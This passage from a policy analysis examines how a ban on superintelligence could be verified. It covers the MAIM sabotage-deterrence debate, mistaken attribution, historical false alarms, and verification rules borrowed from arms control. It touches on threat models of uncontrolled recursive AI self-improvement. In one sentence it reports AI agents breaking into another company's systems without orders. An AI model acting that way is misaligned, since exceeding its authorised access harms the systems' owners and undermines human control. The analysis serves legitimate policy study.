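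A dishonest accuser would presumably choose a charge that is hard to disprove, such as a deleted model, a secret research team or a cluster with no fixed location. The MIRI draft makes such charges easier to bring because it bans certain research and even small unsupervised clusters, the violations an innocent state would have most trouble disproving.

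## What happens if rivals answer suspicion with sabotage?

A state that suspects a rival of building a dangerous AI could secretly try to sabotage the project instead of making an accusation. It would not have to convince a treaty body, or even an ally, that its suspicion is right. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the US-based Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the training-data company Scale AI.

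*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" can expect its rivals to sabotage it. They need neither a treaty nor a finding of non-compliance to do so. A ban would not rule out such sabotage, and the one Scher and colleagues propose would authorise force as a last resort.

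### The case for MAIM

A state that built a superintelligence could dominate all the others if it had sole control, or destroy everybody if it lost control. Its rivals lose in both cases, so they have a strong reason to act before the project succeeds.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this is already the default situation between powerful states. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives several reasons. Leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology as part of their job.

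These facts show that states could sabotage each other's AI projects, but not that the prospect deters anyone. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, asks why nobody was yet seeing threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. Successful covert sabotage would stay secret, so its absence from the news proves little, but a threat can deter only a government that knows about it.

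MAIM's proposed responses escalate from spying to open war. For each step, the table adds what the victim would probably notice and how the victim might misread it.

| Step | What the victim notices | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Perhaps nothing, or signs of a break-in | Taking monitoring for theft or for preparation of an attack |
| Covert sabotage | A project that goes badly | Taking sabotage for bad luck, or bad luck for sabotage |
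| Open cyberattack | Obvious damage | Blaming the wrong state |
| Strike on a data centre | Destruction, usually of known origin | Expecting a wider attack to follow |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | Seeing an attempt to destroy the state itself |

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several safeguards. States should explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should agree which projects are destabilising and which are acceptable, partly to protect data centres that only run consumer services. New data centres should be built far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections, perhaps with the help of AI, would eventually reduce reliance on spies.

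Even with these safeguards, a state could sabotage a project that was not a bid for dominance. It could also mistake an ordinary failure of its own for sabotage, or recognise real sabotage and blame the wrong country.

### Attacking a harmless project

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives a hypothetical example of a false alarm. American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington activates its sabotage plans, and China retaliates.

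This mistake is easier to make under MAIM than under the MIRI draft, where inspectors can at least try to measure the size of a training run. Whether a project is a "bid for dominance" depends on what it will be able to do and what its owner intends, and a foreign government has to guess at both.

Arnold thinks guesses about a rival's progress will often be poor. Chips, computing and data centres are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms may matter just as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and in many laboratories at once. Spying can also provoke a rival, because an agent who can measure a laboratory's progress can probably steal its secrets too. And a state that fears sabotage has good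 reason to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced.

A government that receives an alarming but uncertain report must choose between waiting for a better one and attacking while it still can. Its rival knows this and may decide to attack first. Arnold calls the result a "preemptive spiral".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. They have a point, since an ambiguous report would frighten a government with or without a doctrine of sabotage. But a frightened government that had adopted the doctrine would also have sabotage as a planned response. Their defence depends on states adopting the talks and inspections as well as the threats, and a state can adopt the threats without any other state's agreement. They say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification.

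They do offer a line that states should not cross, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, with each generation designing the next. Abecassis doubts that a rival could see a state cross it. AI's help to researchers grows smoothly, so a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. From outside, a data centre full of AI agents designing better AI also looks much like one full of agents writing ordinary software, which MAIM would allow.

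The two sides also disagree about how much warning there would be. Abecassis notes that some people think a recursion could run too quickly for rivals to detect and respond to it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months to years. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals, for example, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

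The comparison is only partly convincing. A state that takes down a power grid knows what it has done, but a laboratory that lets AI do a little more of its research each month may not know when it has gone too far. Developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, as Abecassis points out, so they cannot reliably stay below a limit defined by a model's abilities, even if they want to.

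Inspections would help, but MAIM's plan for getting them may be circular. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can use the threat of attack to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that the state cannot make a credible threat until it can tell when its rival has crossed the line, which requires inspections. It could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but he describes this as a kind of blackmail that states would have reason to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could begin with rough limits and refine them through regular talks. That could work between governments that are already talking, but it would help little if a crisis began before the talks.

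### Taking a failure for sabotage

Large training runs break down even without sabotage. If each chip failed once in ten years on average (an invented figure), a run on 100,000 chips would have about 27 failures a day. Most would cause little alarm, because technicians can find the dead chip and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

A model that finishes training but performs worse than expected is harder to explain. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training outcomes are hard to predict even without bugs. This makes covert sabotage attractive, because the victim may blame the poor result on bad luck. It also means a developer may suspect sabotage when there was none.

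Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has interfered with a certain run. Interference would produce a disappointing model 80 per cent of the time, but 30 per cent of runs disappoint anyway. If this run disappoints, the probability of sabotage rises to

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 12 per cent.

If the government had started at 50 per cent, the same disappointing model would raise its estimate to 73 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate a problem with MAIM. For the deterrent to work, each state has to convince the other that it is ready and able to sabotage AI projects. But the more convincing a state is, the more likely its rival is to blame it for accidents.

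Good records could clear an innocent rival. Abecassis observes that developers track a model's performance closely, so they would probably notice interference before training ended and could return to an earlier copy. But the supposed victim holds the records, so a government that wanted an excuse to attack could announce that someone had sabotaged its laboratory and refuse to let anybody check, citing security.

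### Blaming the wrong saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect attribution to get harder as AI improves. Advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and some attacks might come from AI systems with no clear operator. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises a similar worry about new weapons that would be very difficult to trace, because aggressors are deterred only if they think they might be caught.

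Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. A laboratory may hesitate to start a project that somebody will probably wreck, even if it will never find out who did it. This is correct, but they also want states to use early, limited attacks to signal growing discomfort and a willingness to go further. If the victim thinks the attack was an accident or somebody else's work, it receives no signal or the wrong one.

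The victim may also retaliate, but it first needs to identify the attacker. American officials would naturally suspect China, but Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that Russia may have more reason to attack American AI projects, because it cannot compete with them. Russia would also benefit if its attack led the United States to retaliate against China. The attacker might not even be a government. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without orders.

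### Would the threat stop anyone?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state would dare to launch a serious attack. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. Chinese leaders who fear American superintelligence might still fear nuclear war more. Mazarr, of RAND, adds that the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and that neither could hit all of those in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

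Abecassis focuses on whether the attacks would achieve much. He reports that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and the best-known sabotage of this kind, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. Developers can rebuild hardware and restart training. In exercises he has taken part in, teams playing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's projects, but he had not yet seen sabotage stop AI development altogether. He concedes that this is a small sample, and the players know little about how a real laboratory would cope.

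If sabotage only delays a project, a determined state may decide to carry on. According to the RAND critique, a state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers an attack. Defiance at least offers a chance of success, and a project that finishes before anyone attacks it might give its owner the means to prevent later attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. They argue that protecting a project against attack takes money and time away from research. A rival that protects its project anyway, refuses inspections and ignores limited attacks also reveals a good deal about its intentions, they say. The first argument is sound, but the second is weaker, because a state with a harmless project would also protect it from anyone who had threatened to sabotage it.

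Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China uses sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If China succeeds, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, his estimate of the chance that MAIM works roughly as its proponents predict.

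The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. Delaney does not highlight this number, but this outcome is the one most likely to lead to war. His probabilities are personal judgements, so both results are rough estimates.

RAND researchers have proposed making AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each disperse and protect its own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable to each other, and would discourage protection that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

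Both positions have a serious weakness. Vulnerable projects tempt nervous rivals to attack, perhaps by mistake. But if states protect their projects well against hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing, but calls this "a dangerously unstable situation". The RAND approach looks better if AI progresses too slowly for anyone to gain a decisive lead, as Mazarr expects. If one state could pull far ahead within months, a promise not to interfere would be very hard to keep.

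### What formal models add

Several researchers have tried to work out mathematically whether states would race, strike or hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race for human-level AI with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a nuclear first strike has an up-front cost *I* and disarms the enemy with probability *p*. If it fails, the attacker suffers losses of *D* in a nuclear war. Striking first then makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

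(*I* + (1 − *p*) × *D*) / *p*.

With *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, a strike that works 90 per cent of the time is worth launching if the prize exceeds about 122. If the enemy hides its missiles so well that the strike works only 10 per cent of the time, the prize has to exceed 9,100. Reliable retaliation therefore makes waiting safe for both sides. Under the model's assumptions, the loser of an AI race has no such protection, because the winner dominates it completely and a failure of control ruins both.

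This is a good reason not to expect MAD to reappear on its own in AI, but it does not refute MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say their deterrent relies on disrupting a project before it succeeds and does not need retaliation afterwards. The result also depends on the assumption of total victory, which Mazarr rejects. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one state complete control.

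*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question whether states need such threats to hold back. In its model, a moratorium on superintelligence serves each state's own interest best under certain conditions. If governments believed those conditions held, threats of sabotage would add danger for little benefit. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests a more modest step, in which the United States convinces rivals that it would not use superior AI to trample them. Even partial success might keep a frightened government from starting a preventive war.

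### How small risks add up

A low yearly risk of a mistaken attack becomes a high one if the standoff lasts. If one side has a probability *q* of wrongly attacking in any year, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If a side has a 3 per cent risk of wrongly attacking each year, the chance that it does so at least once in ten years is 26 per cent (1 − 0.97^10). If two sides each run the same risk, the chance that at least one of them wrongly attacks in that time is 46 per cent (1 − 0.97^20). Nobody has measured the yearly risk, so the table also shows results for two other values.

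| Yearly risk per side | One side, ten years | Two sides, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 3% | 26% | 46% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% |

A "wrong attack" can be anything from a botched hack to a missile strike, so 46 per cent is not the chance of a war. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold, because governments may learn from near misses or grow more nervous as AI improves.

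It also treats the two sides as independent. But one crisis could frighten both at once, which would mean more years in which both attack and more in which neither does. A mistaken attack by one side would also make an attack by the other much more likely.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk slightly lowers the ten-year risk. Suppose the yearly risk is the same for both sides and equally likely to be 0.5 per cent or 5.5 per cent. The average is still 3 per cent, but the chance of at least one wrong attack in ten years falls from 46 per cent to about 39 per cent, because in half of the cases the standoff is fairly safe throughout.

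The 3 per cent could come from three false alarms a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of provoking an attack. Better monitoring would reduce the number of false alarms, and a stricter standard of proof would make a government less likely to act on each one. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a temporary arrangement that should hold for some years until states can build something more stable. If it lasted three years, the combined risk from both sides over that period would be 17 per cent.

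Whether states should adopt Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends partly on how it changes the risk of unplanned attacks, which exists without it too. If that risk would otherwise be 5 per cent a year, and MAIM's talks and inspections cut it to 3 per cent, the risk of at least one attack over twenty years falls from 64 to 46 per cent. If MAIM's threats instead raise the yearly risk from 1 to 3 per cent, the twenty-year risk rises from 18 to 46 per cent. Supporters and critics of MAIM disagree mainly about which of these cases is closer to the truth, and no experience with AI yet settles it.

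### Khartoum, 1998

States have acted on mistaken warnings before. The United States launched a missile strike on Sudan's Al-Shifa factory based on an unconfirmed soil sample, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania.

The disputed substance was EMPTA, which can be used to make the nerve agent VX. Blair (2013), in *Lessons unlearned*, blames the strike on inadequate chemical analysis and a poor understanding of what the sample meant. He quotes a 1998 report by a researcher at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, who thought someone might have made or stored a small quantity of such an ingredient at the factory, or carried it through or near the site. But the researcher concluded that the factory "probably had no role whatsoever" in developing chemical weapons. So even if the laboratory identified EMPTA correctly, the sample could not show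 that anyone at the factory was making a weapon.

The United States risked little by mistakenly striking the Al-Shifa factory, because Sudan could not strike back at a comparable target. A missile attack on a Chinese or American data centre would be far more dangerous to the attacker, and leaders would presumably demand better evidence. Covert sabotage is more like the Al-Shifa strike, because it seems to require few resources and the attacker expects to avoid retaliation. Officials may therefore accept evidence that they would reject for an open strike.

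### Near Moscow, 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre outside Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

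Petrov reported the alarm as false. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of rockets. Petrov did not command any missiles, so nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack, and they might also have waited for the radar.

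### Would the same safeguards protect AI rivals?

Nuclear deterrence survived this alarm and others, but we cannot tell from one Cold War how much of that was luck. Petrov's case suggests reasons why a false warning need not lead to an attack, though some apply to AI better than others.

Petrov had minutes, but a government that suspected a dangerous training run would probably have longer, perhaps days or weeks. Even the 12-day run in the hypothetical warehouse would leave time for a telephone call and perhaps a visit. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion would take months, haste should be much less of a problem than it was in 1983.

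The ability to absorb a first blow is less likely to carry over from the Cold War. Soviet leaders could wait because enough of their missiles and submarines would survive an American attack to destroy the United States. Mazarr argues that the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to do so. A government that expects to be helpless once its rival builds superintelligence will find it hard to ignore even a doubtful warning. Delaney thinks such a government's nuclear weapons might still protect it, since even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead. Leaders who shared that view could be patient.

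A mistaken nuclear attack would also have been so catastrophic for the attacker that any doubt was a strong reason to hold back. A mistaken hack would do less harm, which justifies acting on weaker evidence under the earlier rule for choosing a standard of proof. AI rivals might therefore make more mistakes than nuclear rivals did, though most would be much less serious. But a minor mistake could lead to larger ones as each side responds to what it believes the other has done.

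Petrov could check the satellite warning against radar, which would have detected real missiles soon afterwards. An analyst watching a data centre has satellite images, intercepted messages and perhaps an informant, all of which may fit either an ordinary project or a dangerous one. Inspectors could provide some of the missing evidence if both sides let them in before a crisis.

The Soviet alarm would have proved false within about half an hour anyway, when no missiles arrived. But if rivals wreck an AI project, they cannot find out whether it would have produced a superintelligence, and they can count the attack as a success even if the laboratory was designing a chatbot. An open strike may also drive out the people best placed to find out, as happened when the IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in 2025.

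## Which rules could reduce mistaken and abusive accusations?

Petrov could check his satellite warning against ground radar. Accusers and defendants in arms control disputes have rarely had such a good second source, and governments have tried various rules to compensate for the lack of one. Each rule addresses a particular mistake or abuse, and each can fail in its own way.

| Rule | Problem it addresses | Where governments have tried it | How it failed or could fail |
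|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator who needs no Security Council vote | Charges that nobody checks | UN Secretary-General's mechanism | The host refuses entry |
| Split samples | Laboratory mistakes | OPCW | Laboratories share a flaw, or results leak |
| Publishing evidence and dissent | Overconfident findings | International Court of Justice, partly the OPCW | Sources are exposed |
| Private clarification first | Misunderstandings | US-Soviet commission from 1972 | A violator gains time |
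| Costs for abusive requests | Fabricated charges | In the CWC, with no known use | Honest accusers keep quiet |
| Voluntary visits | Doubts among third countries | Georgia, 2018 | The accuser stays away |
| Incident channel | Accidents that look like attacks | Nuclear hotlines from 1963 | Nobody answers |

### An investigator who needs no vote

The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons without asking the Security Council. This power developed during the Iran–Iraq war, when UN experts confirmed in 1984 that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had been used against Iranians. In 1987 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate any such report from a member state, and the Security Council endorsed this the next year. The Secretary-General has no permanent inspectors for this work and picks a team for each case from a roster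 of experts and laboratories that governments nominate.

The mechanism worked fastest in Syria in 2013. A team under the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström arrived in Damascus on 18 August to investigate earlier incidents. Three days later, sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Ghouta. The team gained access five days after the attack, and on 16 September it reported "clear and convincing evidence" of rockets containing sarin. It was lucky to be a short drive away, and its mandate did not include saying who was responsible. The OPCW's investigators did have to say who was responsible at Ltamenah, and they took three years.

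Even when no Security Council vote is needed, investigators need permission to enter. Zanders recalls that in March 1988 UN investigators could not travel to Halabja, an Iraqi city where Iraq had used chemical weapons, because Iranian forces held it. The mechanism also covers only the use of weapons, so an equivalent for an AI ban would have to cover development, and states would have to agree on joining to admit its investigators. A refusal would then be a breach in itself, as North Korea's was in 1993. The United States and China may not accept such a rule, since the MIRI draft gives both a veto over inspections.

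In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked the Secretary-General to review the existing mechanism's rules, which date from 1989, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). All of them except Algeria had raised the subject a year earlier, in the *Joint Statement In Support of the Efforts to Strengthen the United Nations* (2025). The rules may well need updating, since biologists can now sequence a germ's genes in hours. But a review could also add conditions that slow investigators down. Russia ended the Syria inquiry with its vetoes in 2017, so other members have good reason to read any amendments closely.

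### Splitting the evidence

The American case in the yellow rain affair relied on one university laboratory, and two other laboratories could not confirm its highest reading. The OPCW guards against this by sending samples from an investigation to at least two designated laboratories. To earn and keep that status, a laboratory must pass regular tests in which it identifies chemicals in samples that the OPCW has prepared. The OPCW also mixes in control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, without telling the laboratory which are which. Laboratories on the Secretary-General's roster for biological samples face no compulsory test of this kind, although several governments organise practice rounds.

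Controls can themselves lead to false accusations. In 2018 the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent that had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different chemical, in the samples. The OPCW explained that it had put an ingredient of BZ into a control sample to test the laboratory. The explanation was sound but took longer to follow than the accusation. An inspectorate would do well to publish its use of controls before any dispute begins.

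To calculate the benefit of extra laboratories, suppose each one detects 90 per cent of real violations, wrongly reports a violation in 5 per cent of innocent cases, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule for a positive result | Violations detected | Innocent cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 90% | 5% |
| Both of two laboratories | 81% | 0.25% |
| At least two of three laboratories | 97% | 0.7% |

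Requiring two laboratories to agree misses more violations than relying on one, but requiring a majority of three produces fewer missed violations and fewer false accusations than a single laboratory, because one mistaken result can no longer decide the case. The figures are invented, and the advantage would again shrink if the laboratories shared a weakness.

Under an AI ban, the samples would often be training records, which are easier to split than soil because every copy of a file is identical. Operators could give the inspectorate a *hash* of each record when they make it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it would almost certainly be different if the file were later changed. After an accusation, inspectors would check the records against their hashes. Laboratories in three countries would then each repeat randomly chosen parts of the training. The inspectorate could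 add control records, some from genuine permitted runs and some it had forged, to test whether the laboratories could tell them apart.

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the record since its owner registered it, but the record may have been false from the start. Secrecy is a harder problem, because sending a model to three countries gives each of them a copy. It would be safer for the three teams to work in one guarded building, on separate computers that cannot send anything out. But if all three used the same software to compare records, one bug could lead all of them to a wrong conclusion.

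Inspectors could take several chips at random from the same rack and have different laboratories check them for tampering, since a single chip cannot be cut into three useful pieces. Few laboratories outside the industry could do this well, and those that could would probably need the manufacturer's confidential designs. China might not trust a test that depends on Nvidia's help, and the United States would feel the same about Huawei's.

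### Publishing the evidence and the disagreements

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes that investigators missed. In the yellow rain case, a zoologist explained the pollen over the telephone after someone described it to him. Publishing disagreements also shows how secure a conclusion is. The International Court of Justice does this routinely, and several judges attached dissenting opinions to its judgment in the Corfu Channel case.

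In a secret estimate in October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The estimate recorded a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which found no compelling case for this and turned out to be right. The public version, released the same month, attributed the judgement only to "most analysts", so readers could not tell who disagreed or why.

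Publishing all the evidence would have serious drawbacks. A precise account of a dealer's missing chips could identify the clerk who leaked the information, and a sharp satellite image shows a rival what the satellite can see. Governments that expect to lose a source this way will share less with investigators. Future violators could also learn what to hide from published computer logs. The OPCW's compromise is to publish a report with a confidential annex that all members can read. This is sensible, though an accused member can read the annex too.

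A treaty body could almost always safely publish how many sources it had, whether they were independent, which explanations it had considered, and whether any of its experts disagreed. Critics of the OPCW's Douma investigation complain mostly about an expert opinion that the organisation allegedly left out. The OPCW could have included a paragraph explaining that opinion and why it was rejected without revealing any secret source, and its critics would have had much less to complain about.

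### Asking first, in private

A private question can clear up a misunderstanding before either government has a public position to defend. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss compliance with their first treaties on nuclear missiles. The Soviets complained there that large shelters the Americans had put over missile silos during building work blocked the view from Soviet satellites. The Americans said the shelters protected the concrete from the weather, and in 1977 they cut the size of the shelters by about half. The Americans asked about new Soviet silos and eventually accepted that these were for launch control, not extra missiles.

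The commission was much less effective at dealing with a real violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviets insisted that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the breach only in 1989, after a change of leadership. Private talks work well when the accused has an innocent explanation or is willing to change something, but a guilty government can use them to delay.

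A rule that requires clarification before a formal complaint should therefore set a short deadline, such as the five days in the MIRI draft. It should also oblige the accused to preserve its records as soon as the question arrives, because it might otherwise delete them. Russia's exchange with Washington in June 2022 suggests that the accuser should have to send legible documents and specific questions, and that the deadline should run only from the time it does so.

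### Making abuse costly

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test-ban treaty both let their councils make an accuser pay for an abusive inspection request, but neither rule is known to have been used.

The danger is that a penalty will deter honest accusers more than dishonest ones. Take the invented losses from the discussion of standards of proof, where a needless inspection costs 1 and a missed violation costs 19. A state that accepts these figures will ask for an inspection when it thinks the probability of a violation is above 5 per cent. If the treaty also charges it a penalty *F* whenever inspectors find nothing, it will wait until the probability exceeds

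(1 + *F*) / (1 + *F* + 19).

A penalty of 5 raises the threshold to 24 per cent, and a penalty of 18 raises it to 50 per cent. A state that sincerely puts the probability of cheating at 20 per cent would then keep quiet, even though an inspection would be well worth making. A government that only wants publicity might willingly accept the penalty. The cost of one inspection is trivial for a superpower but could matter to a small country.

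A penalty should therefore depend on bad faith, not on whether the inspectors found anything. Bad faith is hard to prove, but some conduct is good evidence of it, such as knowingly submitting a forged document or rejecting answers before hearing them. Repeating a charge in one forum after another with the same evidence is another sign. According to Zanders, several elected members of the Security Council said after the 2022 vote that a complainant could not simply reuse evidence that had failed to convince another body. They expected substantial new evidence before taking further action.

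That expectation would make a useful formal rule, and it would put little burden on an honest accuser, because a state that learned something new could still return. It would have stopped Russia from taking the same dossier from Geneva to New York within two months. It would not have stopped the charge altogether, since Russia could have presented the documents that Tulsi Gabbard released in 2026 as new evidence. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as new, and in a body that works by consensus, as BWC meetings do, the accuser could block that decision.

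### Opening the doors

A state that expects accusations can invite other states to visit its facilities without waiting for a formal request. In 2018 Georgia opened the Lugar laboratory near Tbilisi, a frequent target of Russian accusations, to a *peer review*, in which experts from other BWC members tour a site and question its staff. The visitors saw nothing inconsistent with peaceful work. That December, Georgia and Germany presented the other members with a paper on the visit.

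Russia had declined to take part and went on accusing the laboratory. A visit cannot prove much to a determined accuser, because the host chooses the date and can move things beforehand. But Georgia also had other governments to convince, and for them a report by named specialists was better evidence than a denial. A company or state under an AI ban could likewise invite foreign engineers to inspect a data centre that had begun to attract press coverage. It would also have to give them records of what the chips had been doing before the visit.

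Zanders recommends similar openness to the European Union. He wants it to publish a yearly report on all the biological assistance it gives other countries, and to keep old reports online so that anyone can check whether its account has changed. He says the scientists who do the work should brief BWC members, because programme managers cannot answer the same detailed questions. He also wants the EU to respond immediately to any accusation, however far-fetched, since people may half remember a debunked story years later and find the next one easier to believe.

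This advice is easy to follow, and the Ukrainian case partly supports it. Because the United States had published many of its project documents, Zanders could show that the supposed secrets Russia revealed were already public. But publication had not prevented the charge, and it had given Russia much of the material for its dossier. Replying to everything also takes up scientists' time and lets the accuser choose the subject. Zanders does not expect openness to be enough. He argues that the BWC needs a proper institution that can verify and investigate, with bodies that can decide some matters by majority vote. OPCW members voted this way in 2018 when they gave their staff the power to name culprits.

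### The talks on verifying the biological weapons ban

BWC members were still far from creating such an institution in late 2026. They had negotiated a legally binding verification protocol in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The 2022 review conference put verification back on the agenda by setting up the working group in which Russia later raised its questions about Ukraine. The group, which works by consensus, failed to finish its report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025).

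The BWC Working Group came closer to agreement in August 2026. Richard Guthrie, who follows the talks for a network of non-governmental organisations, recorded in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. The talks were further from success than this figure suggests, because the disputed passages included the role of consensus, and all agreement on single paragraphs lapses if members do not adopt the whole text. On the first day, some delegations refused to confirm wording they had already accepted in private. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over export controls, which some members see as a safeguard and others as an obstacle to peaceful science.

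Delegates were negotiating the agenda of a future working group on verification. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures, while India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members. By the last day, they had agreed on almost all the subjects it would discuss. Even full agreement would lead only to more talks, without providing any inspectors. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections to the draft report in recent sessions. Members had one more session, on 7–11 December 2026, before the group was due to report to the 2027 review conference.

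Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum would work better. He suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. That might lead to better investigations of attacks, but it would not help with a charge like Russia's, which was about developing weapons, not using them. Negotiators of an AI ban should note that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without inspectors, and that 51 years later its members were still debating what to discuss about adding them.

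### A telephone line for AI accidents

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a way for their countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't about banning superintelligence. Neither government has presented it as a way to check compliance with anything.

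The American account of the dialogue is more specific than the Chinese one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A separate direct channel would let each alert the other to serious incidents. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported Xi saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control.

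Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether this was the promised exchange. Reports of the meeting do not describe a separate session of the dialogue. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but VOA noted that no written statement included this agreement. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning.

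The United States and the Soviet Union settled such details in writing. They opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of war. In 1988 they opened permanently staffed centres, which exchanged routine notices such as warnings of missile tests. Through these exchanges, staff on both sides get to know the equipment and each other's habits before a crisis. The AI channel has no published list of incidents that a government must report, so officials would have to decide during an emergency whether it was serious enough to report.

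A channel reduces the risk of misattribution only if the other side answers, and China and the United States have also had trouble with the channels they already have. After the American air force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined the Pentagon's request for a call.

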